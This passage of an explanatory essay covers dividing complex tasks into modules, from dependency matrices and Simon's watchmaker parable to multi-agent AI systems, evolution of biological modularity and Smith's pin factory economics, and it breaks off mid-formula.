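# Splitting complex tasks into parts, and whether specialised services beat general systems

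## What it means to split a task

Division of labour means cutting a large task into smaller ones and giving them to different people, firms or machines. The alternative is to leave the whole task with one worker who can do all of it. Economists have studied the division of labour since Adam Smith described a pin factory in 1776, and engineers face the same choice when they decide which parts of a computer or an aircraft separate teams can design. Neither arrangement is better in general. Separate workers can work at the same time and each become good at one thing, but somebody then has to make their results fit together, which is harder the more the parts depend on one another.

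The choice has come up again in artificial intelligence. A developer can build a specialised service, which does one bounded kind of task for others, such as reading chest X-rays, or rely on a general system, which can do many unrelated kinds of task. Many of the considerations have nothing to do with computers and also arise in ordinary office work. Suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Somebody has to gather prices, interview the drivers, calculate what each option costs, analyse the interviews and draft a recommendation.

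### Modules and interfaces

A module is a part of a system or task that someone can make or change with little knowledge of the other parts. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, applies the idea to work, where a module is a group of tasks that depend heavily on one another and only minimally on other tasks. Baldwin's example is a medieval smithy and a kitchen, with five people in each. Within each, everyone at some point passes material, energy or information to everyone else. Only a finished pot hook passes from the smithy to the kitchen, so the cook doesn't need to know how to forge iron.

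This works because the smith and the cook agree beforehand on what a pot hook is. An interface is a set of agreed rules like this, by which modules exchange materials or information. For the bus report, the interface might be a one-page form on which the interviewer lists the drivers' objections, how many drivers raised each, and which route each concerns. Whoever drafts the recommendation works from that page and doesn't need to know how the conversations went.

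Cutting something into pieces does not by itself produce modules. In *Modularity in Technology, Organization, and Society*, Langlois (1999) notes that the pieces of a computer program may still depend on one another's inner workings. Langlois also borrows an example from the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel, in which two interior designers each get half of the same room. They would have to talk constantly, so it would be better to give them a room each.

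### A dependency table

It is possible to check a proposed cut before anyone starts work. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, describe a table for the purpose, the design structure matrix. Every subtask gets a row and a column, and a mark in a row means that this subtask needs a result from the subtask at the head of the column. Here is the bus report, in the order in which a council officer might jot the subtasks down:

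| Needs a result from: | Prices | Interviews | Costs | Analysis | Draft |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **Gather prices** | – | | × | | |
| **Interview drivers** | | – | | × | |
| **Calculate costs** | × | | – | | × |
| **Analyse interviews** | | × | | – | |
| **Draft recommendation** | × | | × | × | – |

Several of these marks show an earlier part of the task depending on a later one. Whoever calculates the costs discovers that a price is missing, perhaps for the charging equipment, and somebody has to find it. Analysis of the first few interviews changes the questions for the next few. Writing the draft determines which options the calculation has to compare.

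An obvious way to divide all this between two people is by kind of work: one goes out and collects (prices, interviews), and the other sits at a desk and calculates, analyses and writes. Under that division five of the eight marks connect a subtask of one person with a subtask of the other, and the two will be on the phone all week. Now change the order of the rows and columns, leaving every mark with the same pair of subtasks:

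| Needs a result from: | Interviews | Analysis | Prices | Costs | Draft |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **Interview drivers** | – | × | | | |
| **Analyse interviews** | × | – | | | |
| **Gather prices** | | | – | × | |
| **Calculate costs** | | | × | – | × |
| **Draft recommendation** | | (×) | × | × | – |

Seven of the eight marks now fall within two groups. One group contains the interviews and their analysis, and the other contains the prices, the calculation and the draft. The remaining mark, in brackets, represents a result that has to pass from one group to the other, so the report needs an interface there. The task is nearly decomposable, in Herbert Simon's term, because interactions are strong within each group and weak, but not negligible, between them.

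The direction of the outside mark also matters. The interview findings feed into the draft, and the interviewers never have to wait for the other group. If the draft also raised new questions for the drivers, a second mark would appear outside the groups, pointing the other way, and work would have to go back and forth. Eppinger and colleagues regard such mutual dependence as much harder to organise than a simple sequence, since it often takes many rounds of exchange.

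In a complex project, according to Eppinger and colleagues, the table fills with weak dependences until nearly every task seems to depend on every other. They therefore replace the marks with numbers for the strength of each dependence. A dependence counts as weak if people can guess the missing information fairly well, because the subtask can then start on the guess. Large projects can still contain useful groups. A NASA study of a spacecraft antenna, with more than 50 interrelated design tasks, found a small number of blocks with 5 to 20 tasks in each. Where no clean grouping exists, one person can belong to two groups. *Clustering a DSM*, a tutorial on the method, puts one of seven project members in two teams, which keeps more of the exchanges inside a team without making the teams unnecessarily large.

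The result also depends on which work the table lists. Baldwin describes a firm that makes disk drives and another that builds them into laptops. Manufacturing splits cleanly between the two firms because a finished drive goes to the laptop factory as a single object, much like the pot hook. The design work does not, since each firm's designers constantly need information from the other's.

### What splitting costs

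Coordination cost is the time, money and errors involved in making separately done parts fit together. Some of it arises before the work begins. Langlois compares it to a fixed cost: the designers of the modules must know a good deal about the whole and set the rules in advance, and their mistakes tend to show up only when the finished parts are put together. A council that orders one such report in ten years may spend more on perfecting the interview form than the form saves. Baldwin points out that workers in separate firms must also define, count and pay for whatever passes between them, which is easy when it is a pot hook but harder when it is "a sense of what the drivers think".

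Handoff cost is the part of coordination cost that arises when unfinished work passes from one worker or agent to another, including information lost on the way. If the interviewer falls ill halfway through, a replacement has to work from the notes, which list complaints about seats and heating. Three drivers also mentioned the steep hill by the hospital, but the interviewer left that out because nobody had yet connected hills with battery range. Notes record conclusions, so they omit observations whose importance the writer has not yet grasped. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a study of AI programs that pass work down a chain, gives the same explanation for the losses it measured. It recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

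Even when nothing essential is lost, the successor may have to repeat work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports what happened when AI programs took over half-finished programming jobs, sometimes with only the files and sometimes also with notes or a log of the earlier work. In a repeat check with one pair of models, adding the notes or log cut the median number of logged events by 43–59% compared with the files alone. The share of jobs solved improved less, and less evenly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measures the extra failures when work starts from a summary instead of the full earlier workspace.

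Another reason to keep work together is economies of scope, the savings from producing several things together instead of separately. If the council also wants a report on electric refuse lorries, one office can look up the electricity tariffs once for both.

### A few terms from AI

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Current models can hold a conversation, write reports and program. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make a model better at one kind of task, such as summarising interviews. The context is the text available to a model when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in terms of tokens, the word fragments that such models process. A model that takes over a job has only the information about the earlier work that reaches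 its context, so the interviewer's problem with the notes also arises in AI systems.

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools, such as a search engine. An orchestrator is a program or model that divides a task and assigns the parts to other models or agents.

End-to-end training is the opposite approach: developers train one system to go from raw input to final output without specifying any intermediate results. For the bus report, such a system would take in recordings and price lists and produce a recommendation, without a transcript or cost table specified by a designer. Developers would not have to design an interface between steps, but they would also have none to inspect.

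### Three separate questions

People who argue about splitting tasks often treat three questions as one: whether the task can be split, whether the parts should go to different workers, and whether those workers should be specialists.

The dependency table helps show whether the task can be split, but the council may not need two people even if it can. One officer could do the interviews this week and the costs next week. A second person is worth having if the time saved by working in parallel outweighs the extra work of coordinating, and both could still be generalists. A trained interviewer and a transport economist are worth using only if each does their part sufficiently better than a generalist would. Dividing work by specialism can even make the split worse. The division into collecting and desk work looked natural because it followed people's skills, but it put five of the table's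 eight marks across the boundary.

Baldwin uses a thought experiment to distinguish splitting from specialising. Even if every smith could cook and every cook could forge iron, the best boundary would still be between the smithy and the kitchen, because the two establishments would still have different interests and different information about what was happening at the moment.

The distinction is easy to miss in AI products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that produces research reports. A lead agent plans the work and coordinates several subagents, which search at the same time, each with its own context. Another agent adds the citations. The user sees one product, but the task is split among several agents. Anthropic calls the subagents specialised, but they are general Claude models with different instructions and tools.

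In Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the amount of text the team can process, so it should not be credited to specialists. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in results. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so the team had many more tokens to work with as well as a different organisation.

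The team also had problems at the interfaces between agents. Early on, the lead agent gave briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also judged such teams a poor fit, at the time, for work in which all agents must share one context or depend on one another at many points. It thought most programming had less work that could be done in parallel than research does.

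The opposite confusion can arise when a consultancy delivers the bus report under a single name, although an economist, an interviewer and an editor each wrote a part. A buyer cannot tell from a single product whether a generalist or a group of specialists made it.

### The multiplication rule

Long tasks add some arithmetic. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and all of them must succeed, then the whole task succeeds with probability

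*P* = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, this gives a 90% chance of success over 10 steps and 37% over 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and about 693 at *p* = 0.999. Raising the success rate of each step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

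Splitting a task doesn't by itself stop errors from compounding, because each handoff can also fail. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed 37% of the time. Adding four handoffs that each succeed 95% of the time lowers this to 30%. But the boundaries between parts are also places to check the work. If a checker catches and corrects nine errors in ten, each step in effect succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all hundred steps succeed rises to 90%.

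The rule assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Reliability engineers make the same assumptions in the series model, in which the first component to fail brings down the whole system. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, describes this model and also names models with redundancy, in which a system survives as long as enough of its parts still work.

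AI agents depart from independence in both directions. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total of numbers from a list, a task that needs almost no skill, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Here *p* falls as the task goes on, so a forecast based on the first step is too optimistic. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided the effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, on repetitive prediction tasks, that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

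Errors that cluster have the opposite effect. A worker who gets all ten steps of a task right nine times out of ten, and all ten wrong the tenth time, succeeds at each step 90% of the time. The rule therefore predicts 35% for the whole task, but the true figure is 90%. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found a milder version of this in 19 models that worked through chains of up to 20 subtasks on simulated web services. The rule predicts about 35% for GPT-5.5 on a chain of 20, based on its record on single subtasks, but the model achieved 72.7%. For all 19 models together, the figures were 41.4% predicted and 74.4% observed, excluding two families of chains that contained many tasks no model passed. Part of the gap arises because the grader checked only the last subtask and those earlier ones on which the outcome depended. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because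 a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones.

It is harder to measure how often agents correct their own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that an agent rescued, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. It does suggest that going back a few steps is often a poor remedy. By their count, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

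## Herbert Simon's two watchmakers and nearly decomposable systems

Many complex things consist of parts within parts, such as cells within tissues within organs, or teams within departments within firms. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called all such systems hierarchies, whether or not anyone in them gives orders. Starting from a parable, he argued that hierarchies are quicker to build than other complex systems. He also argued that most hierarchies are nearly decomposable, which makes them easier to understand.

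Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them both. Hora prospers, but Tempus loses his shop because he builds each watch as a single assembly. If he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora designs his watches so that every ten parts form a stable subassembly. He makes a hundred of these, joins them in tens into larger units, and joins the ten larger units into a watch. That comes to 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when the phone interrupts him he loses only the one he is working on.

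Each watchmaker works alone, so the parable bears on whether to split a task, not on whether to hire specialists or even a second worker.

### The arithmetic, and a correction

Simon supposes a 1% chance of an interruption while either man adds a part. By the multiplication rule, Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million. Hora finishes an assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon then compares the two men's working time by multiplying three ratios:

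- Tempus has to complete one assembly per watch and Hora 111, which gives 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, which gives 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, because 0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 20,000.

The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

The mathematician JoAnne Growney worked the problem out twice, in *Planning for Interruptions* (1981), and in a 1982 article with the same main title. The later article has the exact formula. To complete an assembly of *n* pieces, a watchmaker needs on average (1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ starts, where *p* is the chance of an interruption per piece. All but one of those starts end in an interruption, and interruptions come once in every 1/*p* placements. The expected number of placements is therefore

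*E* = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

For Tempus this gives about 2,316,000 placements per watch. Hora needs 10.57 placements for each assembly, or 1,174 for all 111. The ratio is just under 2,000, half of Simon's figure. At ten seconds per placement, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours and Tempus in about 800 eight-hour days.

Simon's ratio is too high because he counts only five placements for each of Hora's attempts. An interrupted attempt does take about five, but nine attempts in ten succeed, and each of those takes ten. Simon's method therefore gives about 610 placements per watch for Hora, when the correct number is 1,174. His calculation for Tempus doesn't have this error because Tempus hardly ever finishes an attempt. Correcting the error halves the ratio but doesn't change Simon's conclusion.

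A change in the number of phone calls matters far more. The same formula gives:

| Chance of interruption per part | Placements, Tempus | Placements, Hora | Tempus / Hora |
|---|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Tempus is faster than Hora when phone calls interrupt them less than about once in 4,800 placements. Hora has to fit 110 subassemblies as well as the 1,000 parts, and with so few interruptions, this small amount of extra coordination work on every watch takes more time than it saves.

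Growney points out that the parable leaves out the hours or weeks Hora spent designing stable parts. Her example is a project of 100 time units with a 5% chance of interruption in each unit. If planning each additional subtask takes 0.1 units, it is best to divide the project into 50 subtasks. If it takes 10 units, the best number is only five.

### A safe that clicks

Simon applies the same argument to problem solving, where the risk is a practically endless search rather than an assembly that falls apart. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100¹⁰ possible combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly would have to test half of them on average, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time, in about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500.

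Once a dial clicks, the burglar can leave it alone, much as Hora can put down a finished subassembly because it is stable. Simon compares this to mathematics, where a partial result serves the same purpose if the mathematician can recognise it as progress towards a proof.

The search would still be possible, though tedious, if the dials clicked only in pairs, when both were right. It would take five searches of about 5,000 tries each, or 25,000 in all. Without any clicks, having ten separate dials doesn't help, because the burglar can't find out whether one is right until all ten are. The saving depends on being able to check a part before the whole is finished.

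Simon was unsure whether the watchmakers or the safe is the better model of evolution. The watchmakers' parts come together in the right order, so the parable probably understates the benefit of stable parts. The safe example may overstate it, because its calculation treats every possible arrangement as equally likely.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

Being easy to assemble in stages is a different property from having parts that leave one another alone afterwards. A watch can go together in subassemblies and still have a mainspring that drives nearly every wheel. Simon's argument about behaviour therefore needs its own definition. In a nearly decomposable system, two propositions hold:

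1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

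Four rooms are enough to show the mathematics. Rooms A₁ and A₂ share a thin wall, and so do B₁ and B₂. Let the strength of the coupling be 1 within each pair and 0.01 between any A room and any B room. The temperature of A₁ then changes at the rate

dA₁/d*t* = 1 × (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01 × (B₁ − A₁) + 0.01 × (B₂ − A₁)

and the other three rooms have equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from the one for A₁ cancels the B rooms. The difference between A₁ and A₂ shrinks at a rate of 2.02 times its own size. Doing the same with the averages of the two pairs gives a rate of 0.04. Differences within a pair therefore fade as e^(−2.02*t*) and differences between the pairs as e^(−0.04*t*), so each pair settles about 50 times faster than the whole. If the rates are per hour, the temperatures could run as follows:

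| Time | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Start | 30.0° | 20.0° | 20.0° | 10.0° |
| 2 hours | 24.7° | 24.5° | 15.5° | 15.3° |
| 100 hours | 20.1° | 20.1° | 19.9° | 19.9° |

For the first two hours, someone could ignore the B rooms and still predict the temperatures of the A rooms to within half a degree. Later the B rooms matter, but only through their average. Which B room was warmer doesn't affect the average of the A rooms.

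The weak links still determine the final temperatures. Without them the A rooms would stay at 25° forever, but the links bring them to 20°. Two teams with weak links between them can likewise work separately for a while, but they eventually have to exchange summaries. How long they can wait depends on how weak the links are. If the coupling between the pairs rises from 0.01 to 0.1, each pair settles only 5.5 times faster than the whole. At 1 this advantage is gone, and the four rooms behave as one system.

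The general result is slightly older than the parable. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems described by a matrix, a table of numbers showing how strongly each variable affects each of the others. The dependency table for the bus report is a crude matrix of this kind, with crosses in place of numbers. If the entries outside certain blocks are close to zero, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. This justified economists' habit of studying one part of an economy while ignoring its weak links with the rest.

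Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, later proved the result for matrices of probabilities. Repeated multiplication has the same two phases as the heat, with the blocks settling first and then the whole. The separation is exact in the four-room example only because all the cross links are equal, and in general it is approximate. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on each group's internal structure.

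### When a weak link has a large effect

Heat flow is a convenient example because the effect is proportional to the cause, so halving the temperature difference halves the heat flow. Many systems lack this proportionality. In the bus report, mentioning the steep hill by the hospital takes a few seconds but could reverse the choice of bus. This link would appear very weak in a table that measured links by the number of messages.

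The philosopher Paul Cilliers raises this problem in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He mostly agrees with Simon. Some complexity theorists had come to see complex systems as flat networks of equally important components, and Cilliers thinks they could have saved themselves trouble by reading Simon on hierarchy. But he calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections that cut across a hierarchy matter less than the rest. Because these connections are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in general.

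*Simon on complexity*, an essay on the 1996 edition of Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, makes a similar objection from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. According to the essay, Simon added a favourable account of chaos theory to that edition but otherwise reused most of the 1962 argument and kept his position on near decomposability. He still recommended "nearly independent theories for each successive level of complexity", with theories to connect the levels. The essay finds this incomplete for social systems. It suggests that during the Arab uprisings of 2011, a broken phone chain or one leader defecting may have decided whether a city rose up. It offers this as plausible speculation and does not show that those events were chaotic in the mathematical sense.

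Simon had already conceded in 1962 that hardly any conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. In the economy, household consumption breaks the pattern because it has strong links to most other sectors. Simon also admitted that hierarchies may seem common partly because people fail to notice or understand other kinds of complex systems. So near decomposability needs to be checked in each case, including both how often people send messages and how much difference a message could make.

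### Does nature supply stable parts?

Simon used the two watchmakers to argue that assembly goes much faster if stable intermediate forms exist. He then used this argument to explain why nature contains so many hierarchies, which among possible complex forms "are the ones that have the time to evolve". The explanation works only if such intermediate forms exist in nature.

*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) presents a calculation in the spirit of the parable, that doesn't settle the matter. The calculation concerns a network of 1,718 interacting proteins in a bacterium. A single random draw is about 10⁵⁷⁰⁰ times less likely to produce such a network than to produce a working group of 100 proteins. But this comparison is weak, since evolution could also add one protein at a time to a network that already works. De Domenico sets aside growth models of this sort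 because they either require information about the whole network each time a protein is added or fail to produce a real hierarchy. The calculation also assumes that working groups exist at every level.

Protein complexes, which are made of several separate proteins, provide more direct evidence. Marsh, Hernández and colleagues (2013), in *Protein Complexes Are under Evolutionary Selection to Assemble via Ordered Pathways*, predicted that the proteins with the largest contact surfaces would join first. They compared this prediction with experiments on nine complexes, some their own and some previously published. The prediction was correct for 23 of 27 steps, so these complexes do pass through definite intermediate forms.

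Marsh and colleagues then asked whether evolution protects the order of assembly. Occasionally two genes fuse, which permanently attaches two proteins that used to be separate. The fusion preserves the order if those two were the first to join anyway, and otherwise disrupts it. Of the 201 pairs of proteins whose fusion would preserve the order, 11.9% had fused in some other species, compared with 3.7% of the 1,286 pairs whose fusion would disrupt it. Evolution therefore favours fusions that preserve the order, although 48 of the 72 actual fusions disrupted it.

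Stable intermediates can also need help to assemble correctly. *Stepwise order in protein complex assembly* (Brown and McMurray, 2025) describes the proteasome, a barrel-shaped complex that breaks down proteins in the cell. Single-celled organisms called archaea have a simple version, built from many copies of a few parts, that can assemble itself. In animals, plants and fungi, the core has 14 different kinds of part with similar contact surfaces, so it can be put together wrongly in many ways. Their cells make additional proteins, called assembly chaperones, that cover a surface until the right partner arrives. The chaperones are not part of the finished proteasome, but the cell needs them to coordinate its assembly because the parts have become more specialised.

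Brown and McMurray also recount how researchers misjudged the structure of a protein complex by studying its parts in pairs. The researchers mixed purified yeast proteins called septins two at a time, noted which ones stuck together, and inferred a short, wide complex of nine proteins, but the real complex is a line of eight. One of the proteins probably exposes the surface for its next partner only after it has joined another, so some pairs that formed in the test tube never touch in the cell.

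### Why living things have modules

Even if nature does supply stable parts, the best design need not consist of them. Biologists have studied this question for decades, because living things are full of modules that nobody designed. In *Life's building blocks*, Huitzil and Huepe (2024) build explicitly on Simon and defend modularity as a general principle of life. Modules can be reused in new combinations, and damage to one tends not to spread. In *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) also start from the watchmakers but stress the drawbacks. Searching only modular designs is much faster because it excludes nearly all possible designs, but the best one is often among those excluded. Modularity doesn't always speed up adaptation either. In one mathematical model they review, it helps an organism with a single badly adapted trait but can slow adaptation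 when all the traits are equally bad.

If non-modular designs often perform better, natural selection should get rid of modules, and in some simulations it does. Lorenz and colleagues describe work by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who let logic circuits and small artificial neural networks evolve towards a fixed goal. No modules appeared, and networks that started out modular soon lost their modules. When the goal instead switched back and forth between tasks that combined the same subtasks in different ways, modules emerged and evolution went faster. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, obtained both effects in a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

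This explanation is limited because, as *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in such an orderly way.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation for modularity, which is that connections, such as nerve fibres, take material to build and energy to run. They evolved small networks to detect whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and the right side of an eight-pixel input. Selection rewarded correct answers in every run, and in half of the runs it also favoured networks with shorter connections.

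After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with a penalty on connections were much more modular than those evolved without one. They scored 0.42 against 0.18 on a standard index that compares the number of links inside modules with the number expected by chance. Separate modules for the left and right inputs evolved in 56% of runs with the penalty and in none without it. The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had solved the first task perfectly needed a median of 3 generations to master the second if they had evolved with the penalty, and 65 if they had not.

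Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find for each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores appeared across the map, including at low modularity and high cost, so the task didn't require modules. Yet the typical run reached a perfect score with a connection cost and only 98% without one. The connection cost seems to have led evolution towards simpler networks, which had fewer connections to get right. It even made networks somewhat more modular on a task that couldn't be split, in which every answer depended on all eight pixels.

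Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, extended the result from modules to modules within modules. Without a connection cost, their networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was. In these simulations, a task that could be split did not produce a split system unless there was also a penalty for links between the parts.

In other simulations, described in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, hosts and parasites kept adapting to each other. Their gene networks evolved new responses but did not become more modular under any settings tried. The cause of modularity in the gene networks of real organisms is still unresolved. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* gives two possible explanations, which the data can't yet distinguish. Selection may favour modules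 because they make later change easier, or it may favour a particular behaviour that happens to require them.

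## The pin factory and the economics of dividing labour

Simon's watchmakers each worked alone. The standard example of several people sharing a job comes from Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith describes a small workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it and a fourth pointed it. There were about eighteen operations in all, so some men did two or three. Together they could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty a day, and perhaps not even one.

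On these figures the division of labour multiplies output per man by at least 240. But the lone man also lacks training and doesn't know how to use the machinery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work. To measure that, we would need to know how many pins a trained man could make with the same equipment by doing all eighteen operations himself, and Smith doesn't give that number. Smith says he had seen such a workshop, but he also drew on French writings about the trade, according to *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making* (Peaucelle and Guthrie, 2011).

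### Smith's three reasons and Babbage's addition

Smith gives three reasons why dividing labour raises output: workers become more dexterous, they lose less time switching between jobs, and they invent machines for the one simple operation that occupies their minds.

Adam Smith's evidence that specialising improves dexterity comes from nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them as a sideline could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never followed any other trade could make more than 2,300. Each boy still worked the bellows, heated the iron and forged every part of the nail himself, so the gain came from specialising in one product rather than from dividing the work of making it.

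Smith illustrated lost time with a country weaver who also farms and goes back and forth between loom and field. Even within one workshop, he thought, a man "commonly saunters a little" between jobs. He illustrated invention with a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine whenever the piston moved. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine and went off to play. Smith admitted that many other improvements came from professional machine makers and scientists.

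A specialist also needs enough of one job to stay busy. Farm work separates easily into steps, but Smith noticed that the same man often ploughed, sowed and reaped a field, because each job was needed for only part of the year.

In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, the mathematician Charles Babbage added that dividing labour saves on wages. A workman who makes the whole article must be skilled enough for the hardest step and strong enough for the heaviest, and his employer pays for that skill and strength even while he does the easy steps. Babbage argued that division lets the employer buy exactly the amount of skill each process needs, in mental work as well as manual.

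Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, quotes an older example from Josiah Tucker, a clergyman who wrote on economics, about the button makers of Birmingham in the 1760s. A man stamped metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away, so he stamped at least twice as many as he could have alone. At the lowest wages Tucker gives, the man earned 14 pence a day and the child one penny. If output only doubled, the pair produced for 15 pence what would have cost 28 pence from men working alone. It would also have cost 28 pence with a second man as the helper, so the whole saving came from the child's low wage. Berg argues that employers also got children's manual dexterity without paying for it, so the low wage doesn't prove the work was unskilled.

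### The size of the market

If ever finer division of labour keeps lowering costs, the largest firm in every industry should end up with a monopoly. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, tries to explain why this doesn't happen. The title is Smith's principle. He thought Scottish Highlanders would be more efficient if they didn't each have to bake and brew, but a scattered population can't keep a baker in business.

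Stigler treats a firm as a series of functions, such as buying materials, making parts and selling the product. Some functions cost less per unit as volume grows, and others cost more. In a small industry, there may be too little demand for a function to support a specialist, so each firm performs it itself at a high cost. Once the industry grows, a new firm can take over the function for all of them. If the industry later declines, the specialists lose their customers and the surviving firms have to take the work back.

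Makers of cotton machinery followed roughly this course. At first, each cotton mill built and repaired machines in its own workshop. Separate machinery firms grew out of these workshops and gradually gave up sidelines such as locomotives. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the firms diversified again, even making refrigerators and oil burners.

Stigler's statistics are less persuasive. Among American manufacturers with more than one plant, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13.0% in 1919 to 10.0% in 1937. But manufacturers with several plants had probably become more important by then, so, as Stigler admits, firms that performed successive steps themselves may have produced a larger share of total output.

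Stigler's most extreme example is gun-making in Birmingham around 1860. A master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from independent makers and sent them to a long series of craftsmen. One prepared the breech end of the barrel, another shaped the stock and fitted the barrel and lock into it, and others polished, bored, rifled and engraved. Most of the workers were in a small district around one church, so parts did not have to be carried far between workshops. American methods later revolutionised the trade, which Stigler takes as a sign that Birmingham's organisation was bad at technical experiment. A craftsman who did one step could improve that step, but was in no position to redesign the gun.

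Even a large market may fail to produce specialists. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, a formal version of Stigler's argument, shows that coordination failures can prevent an efficient split. For example, every firm might keep making a part because nobody sells it, and nobody sells it because every firm makes its own.

### The best size for a team

Smith's England had several pin factories, and pins were cheap to ship, so the factories could seemingly have merged and divided the work still more finely. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, suggest that the cost of coordinating more specialists stopped them, rather than a lack of customers. They concede that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets. But they argue that market size can't usually be what limits specialisation, because any large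 city has many specialists with the same skills. They put more weight on coordination costs and the amount of knowledge available.

In their model, a product requires a continuous range of tasks, all of them essential. A team of *n* people with equal abilities divides the range equally, so each person takes a share 1/*n*. If everyone has one unit of time, each task gets *n* units. Part of that time goes into learning the task, which makes the remaining hours more productive. Output on each task therefore grows as *n*^(1+θ), where θ measures the return on time spent learning. Dividing by the *n* members gives the gross output per person:

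*B* = *A* × *H*^γ × *n*^θ

Here *H* is general knowledge, γ measures how much that knowledge helps people learn their tasks, and *A* is technology. Without other costs, output per person would keep rising as the team grew, until the team included everyone in the market.

But larger teams have more misunderstandings, more breakdowns in supply, more shirking and more members who can hold up the rest. Becker and Murphy write the coordination cost per person as λ*n*^β, where λ sets its level and β how fast it rises with team size. Net output per person is

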